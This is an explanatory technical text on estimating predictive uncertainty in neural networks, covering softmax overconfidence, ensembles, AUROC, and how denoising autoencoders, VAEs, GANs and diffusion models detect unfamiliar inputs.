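# Denoising autoencoders, variational autoencoders and generative adversarial networks as components for estimating predictive uncertainty

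## Predictive uncertainty and the three kinds of model

Predictive uncertainty is how unsure a system should be about its answer to one particular input. Average accuracy does not measure this. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives the example of a patient who wants to know how reliable her own test result is, for which the test's reliability across all patients is a poor substitute.

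Predictive uncertainty is hard to estimate for neural networks because they often give confident answers to inputs unlike anything in their training data. One family of remedies adds a second model that learns what the training inputs look like, such as a denoising autoencoder, a variational autoencoder (VAE) or a generative adversarial network (GAN). *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei et al., 2021) classes autoencoders and GANs as generative rather than discriminative modelling. A discriminative model learns $p(y|x)$, the probability of each answer $y$ given the input $x$. A generative model learns something about $p(x)$, the probability of the input itself. An input is unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), if it comes from a different distribution than the training data, and familiar, or in-distribution, if it comes from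 the same one.

### Why a classifier can be confident far from its data

A neural classifier computes one number per class, the logit $f_k(x)$, and the softmax function turns the $K$ logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p(y=k|x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Training raises the probability of the correct class on the training inputs, and its objective covers no other inputs. Softmax probabilities always sum to one over the known classes, so a cat-versus-dog classifier given a photograph of a violin still divides all the probability between cat and dog.

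Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the mixture can become arbitrarily uneven for a very common type of network. A ReLU unit outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. A network of such units divides the input space into finitely many convex regions, and within each region the logits are a linear function plus a constant, $Vx + a$. For almost any input $x$, the scaled point $\alpha x$ eventually enters one region and stays there as $\alpha$ grows. The logits are then $\alpha Vx + a$, so the gaps between them grow linearly with $\alpha$, and softmax converts a growing gap into a probability approaching 1. With two classes, a gap of 1 gives the leading class a probability of 0.73, a gap of 5 gives it 0.993 and a gap of 10 gives it 0.99995. The proof requires only that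 no two rows of $V$ are identical, which is very likely to hold in a normally trained network. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way to soften overconfident outputs, does not help because the gap still grows with $\alpha$.

Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so images cannot be scaled up indefinitely, and Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not directly cover them. Image classifiers still make confident mistakes. In *Epistemic Deep Learning*, Manchingal (2025) shows a standard classifier misclassifying two pictures from a deliberately difficult test set with confidences of 86.9% and 94.95%, though two chosen pictures cannot show how common such mistakes are. Confidence far from the data also depends on the network's architecture. Hein and colleagues proved that radial basis function networks, whose logits fade with distance from stored reference points, approach a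 probability of $1/K$ for every class far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a suitably built extra class comes to dominate the original ones as the input moves away from the data.

There is a second reason for misplaced confidence, and no change of architecture removes it. By definition,

$$p(y|x) = \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)}$$

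and the division discards how rare $x$ is. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common in the training data, and that some odd input has a probability density of $10^{-10}$ among cat pictures and $10^{-13}$ among dog pictures. A perfect classifier would report "cat" with probability 0.999. That answer is correct on the assumption that the input is either a cat picture or a dog picture of the usual sort, and this assumption is exactly what ought to be in doubt. A model of the inputs would supply the missing number: $p(x)$ is about $5 \times 10^{-11}$, and if familiar pictures typically have densities near 1, something is wrong.

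Trained generative models sometimes assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar inputs than to familiar ones. Early reports of this led Hein and colleagues to change how they trained the classifier instead of adding a generative model.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much training data there is, because the input does not determine the answer. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's limited knowledge, and more data could reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate aleatoric uncertainty with a coin toss, where even the best model can give only a probability for heads and for tails. They illustrate epistemic uncertainty by asking whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may assign 50% to each meaning, as for the coin, but can resolve the uncertainty by looking the word up in a dictionary. A single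 probability is therefore not enough to distinguish the two kinds.

The need to distinguish uncertainty caused by randomness from uncertainty caused by limited training data depends on the options available. If a system must answer immediately, the source of the uncertainty may not matter. If it can decline to answer, refer the case to a human or request more training data, the source matters a good deal, because more examples don't reduce the randomness of an outcome such as a coin toss.

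Unfamiliar inputs fall mainly on the epistemic side. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, trained networks to output a variance $\sigma^2$ next to each prediction $\hat{y}$, using the loss

$$\frac{(y-\hat{y})^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2$$

A large $\sigma^2$ reduces the penalty for an error, but the logarithmic term discourages the network from predicting a large variance everywhere. The network therefore learns where its training data are noisy, for instance at object boundaries and on distant objects. But this estimate captures only aleatoric uncertainty, and Kendall and Gal found that it cannot by itself identify inputs unlike the training data. This is because the loss does not constrain $\sigma^2$ away from the training inputs.

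The border between the two kinds of uncertainty is less firm than their definitions suggest. Measuring an additional feature of each input can separate two overlapping classes, removing uncertainty that looked irreducible, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman and *JUCAL* (2026) both observe. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that full knowledge of a coin's physical state would let one predict even a coin toss better than chance. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, accordingly treat the split as a modelling convention rather than a property of the data. That seems right, and the convention causes few problems so long as the inputs and the class of models stay fixed.

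A low $p(x)$ indicates that training examples were scarce near $x$, which is evidence of epistemic uncertainty but not a measurement of it. The classifier may still correctly label an unusual picture, such as a cat in a snowstorm, and it may fail on an ordinary picture that is ambiguous.

### Deep ensembles, and how AUROC grades a detection score

The standard alternative to a model of the inputs is a deep ensemble, which trains several networks separately on the same task and uses their disagreement to measure epistemic uncertainty. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) recommends five networks by default. Each network starts from different random weights, goes through the whole training set in a different random order, and outputs probabilities, which the ensemble averages. In the paper's experiments,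 giving each network its own random resample of the data made results worse, presumably because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

For classification, the usual way to read off the two kinds of uncertainty relies on entropy $H$, which is zero for a certain answer and largest for an even spread. With $M$ networks, predictions $p_m$ and average prediction $\bar{p}$,

$$\underbrace{H[\bar{p}]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H[p_m]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

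where $I$ is the remainder, an estimate of the mutual information between the answer and the choice of network. Take two networks and two classes. If both networks answer 50/50, the total is 1 bit, the average entropy is also 1 bit, and the epistemic part is zero. If one answers 90/10 and the other 10/90, the average prediction is again 50/50 and the total is again 1 bit, but each network's own entropy is only 0.47 bits. The remaining 0.53 bits are disagreement.

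That remainder can act as a detection score, a number computed for one input, where a higher value means the input is more likely to be unfamiliar. The usual measure of a detection score's quality is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one. Suppose three familiar inputs score 1, 2 and 3, and two unfamiliar inputs score 2.5 and 4. The 4 is higher than all three familiar scores, and the 2.5 is higher than only the 1 and the 2. Five of the six pairs are therefore in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The curve itself comes from sliding a threshold along the scores and plotting the share of unfamiliar inputs above it against the share of familiar inputs above it, and the area under that curve is the same number.

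An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and below 0.5 the ranking is reversed. In a benchmark of 23 uncertainty methods in *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), NatPN averaged 0.220 on clearly unfamiliar images. Reversing its score would have given 0.780, but nobody would know to do so without labelled unfamiliar inputs to check against. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't account for how rare unfamiliar inputs are or show where to set the alarm threshold.

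The same benchmark gives a rough estimate of how much an ensemble helps. It used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, a much larger set with 1,000 classes. Inputs are called "near" if they resemble the familiar ones and "far" if they differ more obviously.

| AUROC | Single network | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 0.872 | 0.901 |
| CIFAR-10, far | 0.912 | 0.928 |
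| ImageNet, near | 0.777 | 0.783 |
| ImageNet, far | 0.779 | 0.820 |

These gains are real but modest, and training took much longer, at about 5 hours instead of 30 minutes on CIFAR-10 and 25 hours instead of 3 on ImageNet. The ImageNet networks all started from the same pretrained weights, which may have limited how much their predictions could differ. The way these differences are measured also matters. Hofman and colleagues took the same ten CIFAR-10 networks, found the lowest and highest probability that any of them gave each class, and scored each input by the range of entropies those bounds allow. This raised the far AUROC from 0.928 to 0.952 without further training.

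Gillis and Trappenberg still describe deep ensembles as the de facto gold standard, but caution that the advantage narrows once the individual networks are well calibrated and that methods needing less computation recover much of the benefit. A more basic weakness for unfamiliar inputs is that ensemble disagreement involves no explicit comparison with the training inputs, as *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) stresses in a study of networks that stand in for engineering simulations. If the members have converged on similar solutions, they agree, and the measured uncertainty is low even where their shared answer is wrong. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) documents this for networks that process graphs. The members agreed even on shifted data where errors grew, and ensembling improved the log loss there by less than 3%.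 The ReLU theorem implies a similar weakness because it applies to each member separately. Far enough from the training data, every member assigns nearly all the probability to one class, so the ensemble's disagreement is high only if the members happen to favor different classes.

Comparing inputs directly with the training data avoids that problem but is not guaranteed to work. Deep deterministic uncertainty, one method in the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, fits a simple density model to a classifier's internal features. On CIFAR-10 it roughly matched the ensemble while using only one network (0.899 near, 0.935 far). On near ImageNet inputs it fell to 0.681, well below the plain classifier.

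### Three ways to learn what the inputs look like

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input into a short internal code and then rebuilds the input from that code. With enough capacity it could simply learn to copy, and a copier reproduces familiar and unfamiliar inputs equally well. The denoising autoencoder blocks this shortcut. During training one adds random noise $\varepsilon$ to each input $x$, feeds the network $r$ the corrupted version, and penalises its distance from the clean original:

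$$L_{\text{DAE}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert r(x+\varepsilon) - x \rVert^2$$

The best possible $r$ outputs the average of all the clean inputs that could have produced the corrupted one, weighted by how probable each is. If the only familiar inputs were the numbers 0 and 10, and the noise had a standard deviation of 1, an ideal denoiser given 9 would return almost exactly 10. To denoise well, the network has to learn where familiar inputs lie.

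The VAE is an explicit probability model. It assumes that each input arises in two steps: a short latent code $z$ comes from a simple distribution $p(z)$, usually a standard Gaussian, and a decoder network then produces $x$ according to $p(x|z)$. The likelihood, meaning the probability density that the model assigns to an input, is an average over every possible code, $p(x) = \int p(x|z)\,p(z)\,dz$, and this integral is out of reach for a neural decoder. So a second network, the encoder, proposes a distribution $q(z|x)$ over the codes likely to have produced $x$. Training then maximises the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which never exceeds the log likelihood:

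$$\log p(x) \;\ge\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)]}_{\text{reconstruction}} - \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\Vert\,p(z)\big)}_{\text{cost of the code}}$$

The reconstruction term is high when codes drawn from the encoder's distribution for $x$ decode to something close to $x$. With a Gaussian decoder of fixed variance, it equals the negative squared reconstruction error, up to constants. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another) penalizes the encoder for producing codes that would be unusual under $p(z)$. For a one-number code with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, it equals $\frac{1}{2}(\mu^2 + s^2 - 1 - \log s^2)$. This is 0 for a code with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and about 2.3 for one with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. The ELBO falls below the true log likelihood by the divergence between the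 encoder's distribution and the correct distribution of codes for that input, so a poor encoder can make an input look less probable than it is under the model.

A GAN dispenses with likelihoods altogether. A generator $G$ turns a random latent code $z$ into an artificial input, and a discriminator $D$ outputs the probability that an input is real training data and not the generator's work. The two networks train against each other in a minimax game:

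$$\min_G \max_D \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The discriminator's updates raise this quantity and the generator's updates lower it. For a fixed generator, the best discriminator is $D(x) = p_{\text{data}}(x) / (p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_G(x))$, where $p_G$ is the distribution of generated inputs. If the generator matches the data distribution perfectly, $D(x)$ is one half everywhere, so the discriminator's output gives no information about the input. A basic GAN has no encoder, so finding the latent code for a given input requires a separate search. Salehi and colleagues also list practical problems: unstable training, results that are hard to reproduce, and mode collapse, in which the generator covers only part of the data.

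A diffusion model is a denoiser trained at many noise levels, from barely visible noise to noise that hides the input. It generates a new example by starting from pure noise and removing the noise step by step.

### Four jobs in a larger system

The most obvious use of these models is to score how unfamiliar an input is. The score can be the reconstruction error for an autoencoder, the reconstruction error or the ELBO for a VAE, and the discriminator's output or the distance between the input and the closest sample the generator can produce for a GAN. Salehi and colleagues explain that the autoencoder score relies on the assumption that a network trained only on familiar data will reconstruct new familiar inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly. For GANs, the assumption is that every familiar input has a latent code that generates a close match, and no unfamiliar input does. Neither assumption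 is reliable. For example, an otherwise perfect reconstruction gets a large error if it is shifted by one pixel.

A generator can also be used only during training, to supply artificial examples of unfamiliar inputs. The classifier learns its usual task on real data and learns to assign equal probability to every class on the artificial examples. Hein and colleagues describe earlier work that used VAEs and GANs to generate such examples near the boundary of the familiar data. The generator isn't needed after training, so it adds no computation to a prediction.

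In the third job, the model generates answers instead of inputs. A conditional generator takes $x$ and a random latent code and outputs one possible $y$; new codes give other possibilities. For a blurred medical scan, it might produce twenty different outlines of the same tumour. The spread of these answers represents mostly aleatoric uncertainty, since it reflects what the input does not determine about $y$. The answers come from a learned version of $p(y|x)$, so their spread is less reliable far from the training data, as with any such model.

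Finally, a model of the inputs can move an input closer to familiar data before the predictor processes it. A denoiser does this directly, a VAE by encoding and decoding the input, and a GAN by searching for the latent code whose output is closest to it. This helps if the input was familiar data corrupted by noise, because the predictor then receives something like its training data. But if the input was unfamiliar, the same step can replace it with a plausible familiar one, and the predictor will then give a confident answer for the wrong input. The system therefore needs to record how much it changed each input and treat a large change as a warning that the prediction may be unreliable.

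## What a denoising autoencoder's correction reveals about an input

A large change by a denoiser is a natural warning sign, but it does not necessarily mean the input is improbable. For Gaussian noise, an exact formula relates the size and direction of the change to the density of the data.

### A formula for the correction

Let $u$ be a clean input and $x = u + \varepsilon$ its noisy version, where $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in every coordinate. The noisy data have the density

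$$p(x) = \int p_{\text{clean}}(u)\, N(x; u, \sigma^2 I)\, du$$

which is the clean density blurred by the noise. Differentiating the Gaussian with respect to $x$ multiplies it by $(u-x)/\sigma^2$, so

$$\nabla p(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\int (u-x)\, p_{\text{clean}}(u)\, N(x; u, \sigma^2 I)\, du = \frac{p(x)}{\sigma^2}\big(\mathbb{E}[u|x] - x\big)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[u|x]$ is the average clean input given $x$, which is the output of the ideal denoiser $g$. Dividing by $p(x)$ and rearranging gives

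$$g(x) = x + \sigma^2\, \nabla \log p(x)$$

The correction $g(x) - x$ is therefore $\sigma^2$ times the score function, the gradient of the log density, which points towards more probable inputs. Despite its name, the score function is a vector, and only its length can serve as a detection score.

The formula concerns the blurred density, but Alain and Bengio (2012) proved in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution* that as the noise shrinks, the correction divided by $\sigma^2$ approaches the score function of the clean data. The result holds for any architecture if the network is flexible enough and has enough data. *Generalized Denoising Auto-Encoders as Generative Models* (2013) traces the idea to Pascal Vincent's 2011 work, which covered only certain denoising autoencoders.

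Suppose the clean data come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise has variance 0.25. The noisy data then have variance 1.25, the score function is $-x/1.25$, and

$$g(x) = x - 0.25 \cdot \frac{x}{1.25} = 0.8x$$

The denoiser moves $x=1$ by 0.2 and $x=5$ by 1.0, both towards zero. The size of the correction ranks the two inputs correctly by density, but it is only five times larger at 5, while the density there is about 15,000 times lower than at 1.

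### Where the correction vanishes

With more than one cluster of data, the size of the correction can even fail to rank inputs by density. Suppose half the clean data is at $-3$ and half at $+3$, in clusters narrow enough to treat as points, and the noise variance is still 0.25. The ideal denoiser is then $g(x) = 3\tanh(12x)$. It moves $x = 0.1$ by 2.4, most of the way to the right-hand cluster. At $x = 0$ the pulls toward the two clusters cancel, so the correction is zero, just as it is at the clusters themselves, even though the density there is about 33 million times lower than at either cluster.

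Alain and Bengio found the same pattern in a trained network. They generated points along a spiral, trained a denoising autoencoder on them, and plotted its corrections as arrows. The arrows pointed to the nearest arm of the spiral and shrank to almost nothing halfway between two arms. Earlier work had treated reconstruction error as an energy, meaning a negative log density up to an unknown constant. Alain and Bengio argued that the error instead measures how steep the energy is, so it is low at both the minima and the maxima of the energy.

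In *Deep Structured Energy Based Models for Anomaly Detection*, Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2016) argue that the probability of an outlier sitting near such a hilltop falls exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. This is plausible for inputs that arrive by chance, because the slope has to vanish in every direction at once. The argument is less reassuring when a search procedure looks for inputs with a small correction.

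The formula also describes an ideal denoiser, but a trained one may behave differently in empty regions. When the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, it moves an example from one of the clusters as far as the midpoint only about once in a billion draws, so training barely constrains the network's output there.

### Lowering a classifier's confidence

Spigler (2017), in *Denoising Autoencoders for Overgeneralization in Neural Networks*, attached a denoising autoencoder $r$ to an image classifier and multiplied the classifier's probabilities by a confidence score:

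$$c(x) = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\alpha}{D}\,\lVert r(x) - x\rVert\Big)\;\Gamma(x)$$

$D$ is the number of input coordinates, and $\alpha$ sets how fast confidence falls as the correction grows. The probability that the multiplication removes from the known classes acts as an implicit option to reject the input.

The factor $\Gamma$ addresses the midpoint problem. It depends on $\gamma(x)$, the average of $(\partial r_i/\partial x_i - 1)$ over coordinates, which is proportional to the average curvature of the log density. Near a peak, the log density curves downwards, so $\gamma$ is negative and $\Gamma$ equals 1. Where $\gamma$ is positive, $\Gamma = e^{-\beta\gamma}$. In the example with two clusters, $\gamma$ is about $-1$ at a cluster and 35 at the midpoint. With $\beta = 5$, Spigler's setting for a two-dimensional demonstration, confidence at the midpoint drops to practically zero. Spigler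 cautions that $\Gamma$ can also reduce confidence in valid inputs.

The main experiment tested "fooling", in which a small generator network adjusted an image until the classifier gave a chosen class a probability above a threshold, even though the image looked like noise to a person. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a threshold of 90%, this worked in all 200 attempts on a plain classifier and in none on the classifier with the denoiser. However, this attack was weak because it optimised the classifier's raw probabilities and ignored $c(x)$. When Spigler attacked the scaled probabilities directly, at a threshold of 99%, 1% of the attempts succeeded.

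Adding the denoiser lowered the classifier's confidence on familiar images. The share of MNIST test images labelled correctly with a confidence above 90% fell from 99.23% to 98.11%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, it fell from 90.91% to 77.8%. Spigler also chose a different $\alpha$ for each threshold, and notes that $c(x)$ was not designed as a probability estimate.

Spigler tested the method purely as a detector by training it on one class at a time and measuring how well it rejected the other nine. Its average AUROC was 0.964, compared with 0.952 for a one-class support vector machine, an older method that draws a boundary around the training data.

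### Keeping a planner near its training data

The problem is worse for a planner that relies on a learned model, because the planner searches for inputs on which the model's output looks good. *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (Boney, Di Palo et al., 2019) studies such planners. A dynamics model trained on past experience predicts the next state from the current state and action. The planner looks for the sequence of actions with the highest predicted total reward $G$, carries out the first action, observes the result and plans again.

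The search favours plans whose results the model overestimates. In a simulated chemical reactor, an unrestrained planner had to raise production from 100 to 130 kmol per hour. It proposed abrupt valve changes, and the reactor soon departed from the model's prediction and exceeded the pressure limit, even though the model was trained on about half a million steps of data.

The remedy was to train a denoising autoencoder on the same experience as the dynamics model, using short windows $x_\tau$ of consecutive states and actions, and to subtract its error from the objective:

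$$G_{\text{reg}} = G - \alpha \sum_\tau \lVert g(x_\tau) - x_\tau \rVert^2$$

Boney and colleagues started from a different objective, $G + \alpha \sum_\tau \log p(x_\tau)$, which rewards plans that resemble past experience. A gradient-based planner needs only $\nabla \log p$, which the denoiser's correction supplies. Getting this gradient from the squared error requires treating $g(x_\tau)$ as a constant while differentiating. They found no benefit from doing so and used the ordinary gradient of the penalty.

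In theory, it matters whether $g(x)$ is held constant. In the two-cluster example, if $g(x)$ is held constant, the penalty pushes a plan at $x = 0.1$ towards the cluster at $+3$. With the ordinary gradient, the penalty pushes it towards the empty midpoint, where the error is zero. Boney and colleagues expected planning not to exploit the denoiser's inaccuracies, because the denoiser models the gradient of the log density directly. That argument supports only the version with $g(x)$ held constant. In their experiments, the penalty evidently did not push plans into empty regions often enough to matter.

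In the reactor, the penalised plan reached its targets in about ten hours, much faster than the hand-designed controllers, and the prediction stayed close to what happened. Half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six joints, was the more demanding test. Boney and colleagues trained three ensembles of dynamics models for 300 episodes each and compared ways of planning with them, including the cross-entropy method, which samples many action sequences, keeps the best and samples again around them, and Adam, a standard gradient-based optimiser.

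| Average return in Half-cheetah | Without penalty | With denoising penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy method | 10,955 ± 2,865 | 12,967 ± 3,216 |
| Adam | failed | 12,796 ± 2,716 |

The spreads are wide, and each average covers fifteen episodes. If the ± figures are standard deviations over those episodes, the gain for the cross-entropy method is about 1.8 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The improvement in gradient-based planning is much clearer, since without the penalty Adam's actions drove the simulator into unstable states. These dynamics models were already ensembles, so the denoiser added something the ensemble had not.

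A simpler density model did not work as well as the denoising autoencoder. Boney and colleagues fitted a single Gaussian, with no correlations between coordinates, to past states and actions and penalised improbable ones. This helped in the first few episodes, but then repeatedly led the planner to a poor solution. In Cartpole, a pole-balancing task with a single action, the learned model was accurate after a few episodes and the penalty made no noticeable difference to the plans.

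The penalty also discourages exploration. When Boney and colleagues trained an agent from scratch with one dynamics network instead of an ensemble, the agent learned to run within a couple of episodes but stopped improving after about ten, and it never matched what the ensemble method reached with longer training. Adding random noise to the actions improved the later results, which suggests that too little new experience was at least part of the cause.

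An earlier paper, *Improving Model-Based Control and Active Exploration with Reconstruction Uncertainty Optimization* (Di Palo and Valpola, 2018), minimised an ordinary autoencoder's reconstruction error when controlling a system and maximised it when collecting data. Seeking out high reconstruction error instead of exploring at random reduced the dynamics model's squared prediction error from 44.8 to 26.2 on an industrial benchmark and from 10.3 to 7.6 for a simulated drone. A planner can thus treat the same kind of error as a risk or as a sign of where more data would help, and a measure of epistemic uncertainty should support both uses.

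### Learning the energy instead of its slope

In *Regularizing Model-Based Planning with Energy-Based Models*, Boney, Kannala and Ilin (2019) objected to the earlier method's use of the denoising error with the cross-entropy method, because the denoising error is not an energy. The cross-entropy method does not use gradients. It ranks whole plans by a single number, which should be an energy.

Their alternative keeps the denoising task but changes the network. Instead of a cleaned-up input, the network outputs one number $E(x)$, and training adjusts it so that a step down the energy slope removes the noise:

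$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert\, x - \sigma^2\, \nabla E(x) - u \,\big\rVert^2$$

The denoiser formula, which Miyasawa derived for one-dimensional Gaussian noise in 1961, implies that the minimum lies where $\nabla E = -\nabla \log p$. The network's output then equals the negative log density of the noisy data up to a constant, which need not be computed because it does not affect a ranking. In the example with two clusters, the ideal energy is 17.3 higher at the midpoint than at a cluster, so the blind spot disappears.

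The objection is correct, but the measured gain was tiny. With the same kind of pretrained ensembles in Half-cheetah, the cross-entropy method scored 13,052 ± 2,814 with the energy penalty and 12,967 with the denoising penalty. The difference was larger when agents learned from scratch. The energy version did best in Half-cheetah, and in Ant, a four-legged task, it learned to walk reasonably well in 4,000 time steps. The noise level in the Half-cheetah comparison was also higher than in the earlier work, so the type of penalty was not the only change.

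Results on outlier detection support this. Zhai and colleagues used a single network to compute both the energy and the squared length of its gradient, which equals the squared reconstruction error. They compared the two scores by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of outliers found. The energy did better on every benchmark except one medical dataset with ten features. The margins were modest, with F1 scores of 0.969 against 0.954 on MNIST and 0.878 against 0.868 on CIFAR-10. They also show seven outliers that closely resembled the familiar class, all with a small reconstruction error and an energy above the threshold. They selected these examples, so the examples are weak evidence of how often this happens.

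Training an energy network determines only the slopes of its energy function, so the difference in energy between two distant clusters depends on the slopes learned in the gap between them. If noisy training inputs rarely fall in that gap, the difference can be badly wrong, and every input in one cluster may look less familiar than it is.

### Choosing the noise

More noise covers the gaps but blurs the density. The ideal corrections for the clusters at $-3$ and $+3$ show how far this can go:

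| Size of the correction | Noise of standard deviation 0.5 | Noise of standard deviation 3 |
|---|---|---|
| $x = 0$ (midpoint) | 0 | 0 |
| $x = 1$ | 2.00 | 0.04 |
| $x = 3$ (a cluster) | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| $x = 5$ | 2.00 | 2.21 |

With the larger noise, the blurred density has a single hump centred on the empty midpoint, so inputs between the clusters get smaller corrections than the familiar inputs do. Alain and Bengio point out that with too little noise, the network gets no training examples away from the data, and its corrections there may be unreliable.

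In *A Geometric Understanding of Denoising Autoencoder with Applications to Image Denoising*, Yan, Lai and Liao (2026) assume that the clean data lie on a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the input, and they analyse denoising as a return to the nearest point on that surface. Their error bound requires the typical length of the noise to be less than the surface's reach, the distance within which every point has a single nearest neighbour on the surface. For the two clusters, the reach is 3, the distance to the midpoint. In an MNIST example with heavy noise, about 0.7 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, two noisy copies of the same handwritten 1 were denoised into a 1 and a 7.

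For real data nobody knows the reach, so practitioners tune the noise level by trial and error. Boney and colleagues used standard deviations from 0.1 to 0.4 depending on the task, and up to 0.9 for the energy network. Both of their papers list the noise level among the most sensitive settings. A system can also combine many noise levels, as diffusion models do.

The type of noise also matters. *STEP* (Micorek, Koziński and Possegger, 2026) looks for abnormal behaviour in video from the positions of people's joints. Adding independent Gaussian noise to each joint stretches bones and produces impossible bodies, so the network uses its capacity on poses that never appear in real video. *STEP* therefore converts each sequence of poces into a small number of principal components, the main ways in which the training sequences vary, and adds the noise to those. Changing one component might turn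 standing into walking.

An energy network trained on these components at several noise levels reached an AUROC of 0.901 on UBnormal, a synthetic video benchmark, about 0.12 above the best earlier method based on body poses. On ShanghaiTech, which uses real footage, the improvement was only 0.003. For time series, *Selective Denoising Diffusion Model for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) applies Gaussian noise through a random mask, so the noise corrupts only some of the values. Accuracy was low when training included no Gaussian noise, and also depended on the maximum noise level.

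### Denoising detectors in 2026

Plain denoising autoencoders are still used as detectors, with uneven results. Yan and colleagues trained one on 4,000 scans of healthy retinas. To score a new scan, they added noise, denoised it and measured the squared distance between the result and the original. The AUROC was 0.849 for diabetic macular oedema, a swelling of the central retina, and 0.837 for abnormal growth of blood vessels. For drusen, small deposits under the retina, it was 0.588, barely better than guessing, probably because drusen alter the image too little to stand out from ordinary reconstruction errors. Over all three diseases together, the AUROC was 0.797.

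*Beyond Penalization* (2026) uses a method closely related to the planning penalty in reinforcement learning, for agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded experience and cannot try anything new. It uses a diffusion model's denoising error to flag unfamiliar states and actions, and sets the threshold at a chosen percentile of the errors on the training data. This is convenient but slightly risky, because a network usually reconstructs its training examples better than new but familiar ones, so the method may flag familiar inputs too often. Setting the threshold on a separate calibration set would avoid that.

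*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar situations in reinforcement learning, warns against treating an autoencoder's reconstruction error as a calibrated probability that an input is abnormal. The error can even rank inputs in the wrong order. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) note in *DUO* that diffusion models sometimes reconstruct unfamiliar inputs better than familiar ones.

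Combining the error with an energy can help, though perhaps not by much. Niimi (2026), in *Revisiting Energy-based Tabular Anomaly Detection*, paired an ordinary autoencoder with a Boltzmann machine, an older type of energy model that does not learn by denoising. On records from a bank's marketing campaign, the autoencoder's error had an AUROC of 0.731 and the energy 0.713, and averaging their rankings raised it to 0.745. On network traffic containing attacks, both AUROCs were already above 0.99 and the combination added almost nothing. Adding any of seven other standard detectors to the autoencoder brought no improvement on either dataset, which suggests that the gain came from information in the energy and not merely from averaging two scores.

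## Diffusion models as denoisers at many noise levels

In a diffusion model, one network learns to denoise at every noise level and receives the level as an extra input, so there is no need to choose a single level. A detector can then test the same image at many levels.

### Adding noise, denoising and comparing

*Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection* (Graham, Nachev and colleagues, 2022) treats the noise as an adjustable bottleneck. An ordinary autoencoder's bottleneck is its code, whose fixed length must be short enough to prevent the network from copying its input but long enough to preserve familiar images. Noise also removes information about the input, but the user can change the amount of noise after training.

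The DDPM-OOD method uses a diffusion model with 1,000 noise levels. It makes noisy copies of the test image at 100 of these levels and removes the noise from each copy step by step. It then compares each result with the original using squared error and LPIPS, which tracks human judgements of similarity by measuring the distance between the two images' internal features in a pretrained image classifier. This gives 200 numbers on different scales, so the method standardises each one by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation of the same measurement on held-out familiar images. For example, if familiar images have a mean error of 0.03 at some level, with a standard deviation of 0.01, an error of 0.05 becomes 2. The detection score is the average of the 200 standardised errors.

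Light noise hides only fine detail, so the low levels test whether the model can restore texture and edges. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that an image's complexity strongly affects what these levels contribute to a diffusion model's ELBO, which suggests that a simple image can pass the low-noise test regardless of its content. Heavier noise leaves only the coarse structure, and the model fills in the rest from what it learned about familiar images. Graham and colleagues show this with a model trained on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Its reconstructions of house numbers still resembled the originals at levels 500 to 600, while reconstructions of unfamiliar images began to differ after level 100 and had almost nothing in common with the originals by level 400. Above about 700, the model mostly generated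 new house numbers for any input, so these levels added little.

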